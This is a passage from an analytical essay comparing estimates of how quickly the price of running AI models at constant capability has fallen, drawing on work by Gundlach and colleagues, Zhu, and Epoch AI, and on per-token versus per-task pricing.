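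The step that removes markups gives inconsistent results. Dividing the first row of the table by the second implies that falling markups made models 1.15× cheaper a year on the science test and 2.5× cheaper on the mathematics test. But a company charges the same price per token whatever the question, so its markup can't depend on the benchmark. Some of the difference between the rows in mathematics probably arose because closed models improved faster at that subject, or because different models were on the two frontiers. Markups on open models may have changed too. If hosts cut their margins or kept their chips busier, the calculation includes the savings in algorithmic progress.

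Hardware is the least troublesome step. Gundlach and colleagues assume that costs fall by 30% a year, but according to the title of the Epoch AI analysis they cite, performance per dollar improves by about 30%, a gain of only 1.3×. Using 1.3× would raise the two algorithmic estimates to about 3.5× and 3.6×. A larger uncertainty is whether a long-run trend in chip prices matches what hosts paid over these 19 months.

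The result also depends on whether the regression treats price or benchmark score as the outcome. A single benchmark score is a noisy measure of capability. When the score is used to predict price, this noise weakens its estimated effect, as errors in compute figures do, and makes the price fall look too slow. Gundlach and colleagues also fitted a version with the score as the outcome, to answer a different question. Solving it for price gives a fall of about 16× a year on GPQA Diamond and 29× on the mathematics test, instead of 5.3× and 11.7×. (The published coefficients match the other results only if the logarithms of price are to base 10.) If prices are noisy, this version overstates the fall, so the true rates for these models probably lie between the two estimates.

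Finally, the average combines very different rates at different levels of performance. The price of achieving scores in the highest range on GPQA Diamond fell 31× a year, while the price for the lowest range fell 1.7× a year. Gundlach and colleagues support their 3× estimate with an outside study that found a 3.1× gain in energy efficiency between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. That figure seems to be a total for two years, which would be about 1.8× a year. In their conclusion, they compare the same study with the 1.7× a year for the weakest models.

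### Price per token and price per task

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, measures the whole market instead of its frontier. The data are 21,024 listed prices from 86 providers between February 2024 and August 2026. Zhu first gives each model a capability score θ, estimated from 64 benchmarks with an S-shaped curve much like the one behind the Epoch index. The price index then comes from a regression:

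log price = α + β × θ + δ_t

The term δ_t is the price level in month t for a model of constant capability, and β is the premium for being more capable. Zhu fits the equation to 13 months of data, keeps only the change between the last two months, then moves the window forward by a month and repeats. Chaining these monthly changes together gives the index. Refitting lets the premium change over time. One extra unit of capability multiplied the price by 2.2 in the earliest window and by 1.6 in the latest.

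From January 2025 to August 2026, the price per token at constant capability fell by 0.73 log points a year, or a factor of 2.1. Statistical agencies usually track each product's price over its lifetime, which gave a fall of only a factor of 1.1 a year. AI companies seldom cut the price of an existing model by much. They release a better one at the old price, and this method doesn't count that improvement.

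The index depends heavily on the spacing of the capability scores, which a check on rankings would not test. Six of the ten benchmarks that link old models to new ones showed signs of favouring models from particular years, possibly because the questions had leaked into training data. Leaving them out hardly changed the ranking of the models (a correlation of 0.998) but slowed the estimated price decline from 2.1× a year to about 1.3×.

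A buyer cares more about the cost of a finished task than about the price of a token. If a new model costs half as much per token but writes three times as many tokens before it answers, each task costs 1.5 times as much. Reasoning models made the two prices diverge in this way. Zhu multiplies each model's price by the number of tokens it uses on a benchmark task, but has only one token count for each model, so the index misses any change over time in the number of tokens a model uses.

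Whether the price per token or the price per task fell faster depended on the window. With a seven-month window, the price per token fell by 0.51 log points a year while the price per task rose by 0.47, though the interval for the price per task, from −0.45 to 1.39, extends well below zero. With a 13-month window, the price per task fell faster than the price per token. A longer window needs more data before it yields its first monthly change, and the task data began only in 2025. The 13-month version therefore covers just five monthly changes, starting in March 2026, while the seven-month version covers roughly a year. The reversal may reflect the different periods as much as the different windows. Zhu preferred the shorter window because a rule set in advance required the two series to have 12 months in common.

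Zhu therefore claims only that the price of a task diverged from the price of a token, not that it rose. With the seven-month window, the gap between the two yearly rates is 0.98 log points, but its interval runs from 0.02 to 1.95, and two simpler methods give intervals that include zero. The per-token decline is better established, ranging from 1.5× to 2.1× a year across windows of 7, 13 and 25 months.

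### Why Epoch AI's declines are much steeper

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found far faster declines. It measured how fast the price per token of matching milestones on six benchmarks fell. The price of matching one milestone, GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, fell 40× a year, and the rates across all milestones ranged from 9× to 900× a year. In September 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate of 13× a year. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the new estimate uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and counts the tokens each model needs.

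| Estimate | Models followed | Price of | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier analysis | Cheapest to reach a milestone | A token | 9–900× |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Cheapest to reach a score | A question | 13× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Price-performance frontier | A benchmark run | 5–12× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | All open models | A benchmark run | 1.2–2.7× |
| Zhu | All models with prices and scores | A token | 2.1× |

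Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why they find smaller price declines than Epoch AI did earlier. They count tokens, start a year later and so miss the market's first price cuts, and have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. The early cuts were large. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, the price of GPT-3.5's level of performance fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19× a year. Once Epoch AI counted tokens too, its average came close to the upper end of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

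Much of the remaining spread depends on how recently models first reached the score. Pplware reports that the cost of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter (75× a year) when that level is new and by 32% a quarter (less than 5× a year) two years later. OpenAI's o3 scored 81% on GPQA Diamond at about $0.30 a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna matched it for $0.0004 a question, a decline of more than 80× a year. A study of newly reached scores will therefore find much steeper declines than a study of old ones, even with the same data and method.

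Zhu's estimate is much lower than estimates that track the cheapest models, mainly because it averages prices across the market. Suppose three equally capable models each cost $10 and a fourth arrives at $1. The lowest price falls tenfold, but the geometric mean falls only 1.8-fold. Epoch AI's method assumes that buyers always switch to the cheapest model, but Pplware notes that real users don't.

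Prices can fall faster than efficiency improves. Epoch AI's earlier table lists GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and at $20 in September 2022, with the same benchmark score. The price alone doesn't show whether OpenAI had found a cheaper way to run the model or had accepted a smaller margin. Epoch AI attributes the declines in its earlier analysis to both competition and efficiency. The company that first reaches a new level of capability may be able to charge extra until others catch up, which would explain why prices fall fastest at first. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* points out that production costs would then be falling more slowly than prices. Epoch AI has not tested whether this early markup explains the pattern.

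### Whether prices confirm the training estimates

The 3× a year estimated from prices matches the rate that Ho's regression on historical models gives for training efficiency. The two estimates use mostly separate data, which could make their agreement valuable, but they measure different things, so there is little reason to expect them to match.

Gundlach and colleagues note that the computation needed to run a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, and so to the square root of its training compute. The square-root relation holds when developers increase model size and data together. On this simple assumption, a training-efficiency gain of 3× a year would reduce running costs by only 1.7×, and a 3× fall in running costs would correspond to a 9× gain in training efficiency, so the two figures of 3× are inconsistent.

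Developers can also trade training costs against running costs. Training a model half the size on three times the data takes 50% more compute but halves the cost of each token. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* lists two other ways to run models more cheaply: quantisation, which stores a model in less memory, and distillation. Neither requires better pre-training methods. Reasoning makes models more expensive to run. In Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models, the newer one used an eleventh of the training compute but cost 11 times as much to run on the same tests. An estimate based on training compute would show a large gain for this pair, while one based on price could show a loss.

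The 3× therefore resembles the training estimates but doesn't confirm them. It does support the weaker claim that models have become cheaper to run for reasons other than better chips, a result that errors in compute records can't have produced. It is weak evidence of the size of the training gain, because intervals of roughly 1.4× to 8× are compatible with any training gain from Gundlach's 2.2× to the Rosetta Stone paper's 6×.

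The same data are more useful for estimating how much benchmark progress came from spending more on each answer, which records of training compute leave out. Among models on the price-performance frontier, GPQA Diamond scores rose by 1.30 log-odds a year, but by only 0.68 with the cost of running the test held fixed. On the mathematics and coding tests, holding cost fixed lowered the estimated rate of progress by less than a fifth. Holding cost fixed made no difference for the seven models that set records on GPQA Diamond, but seven are too few to separate the effect of rising prices from that of time. Running the best available model on these benchmarks became 3 to 18× more expensive each year, even as the price of matching any earlier score fell.
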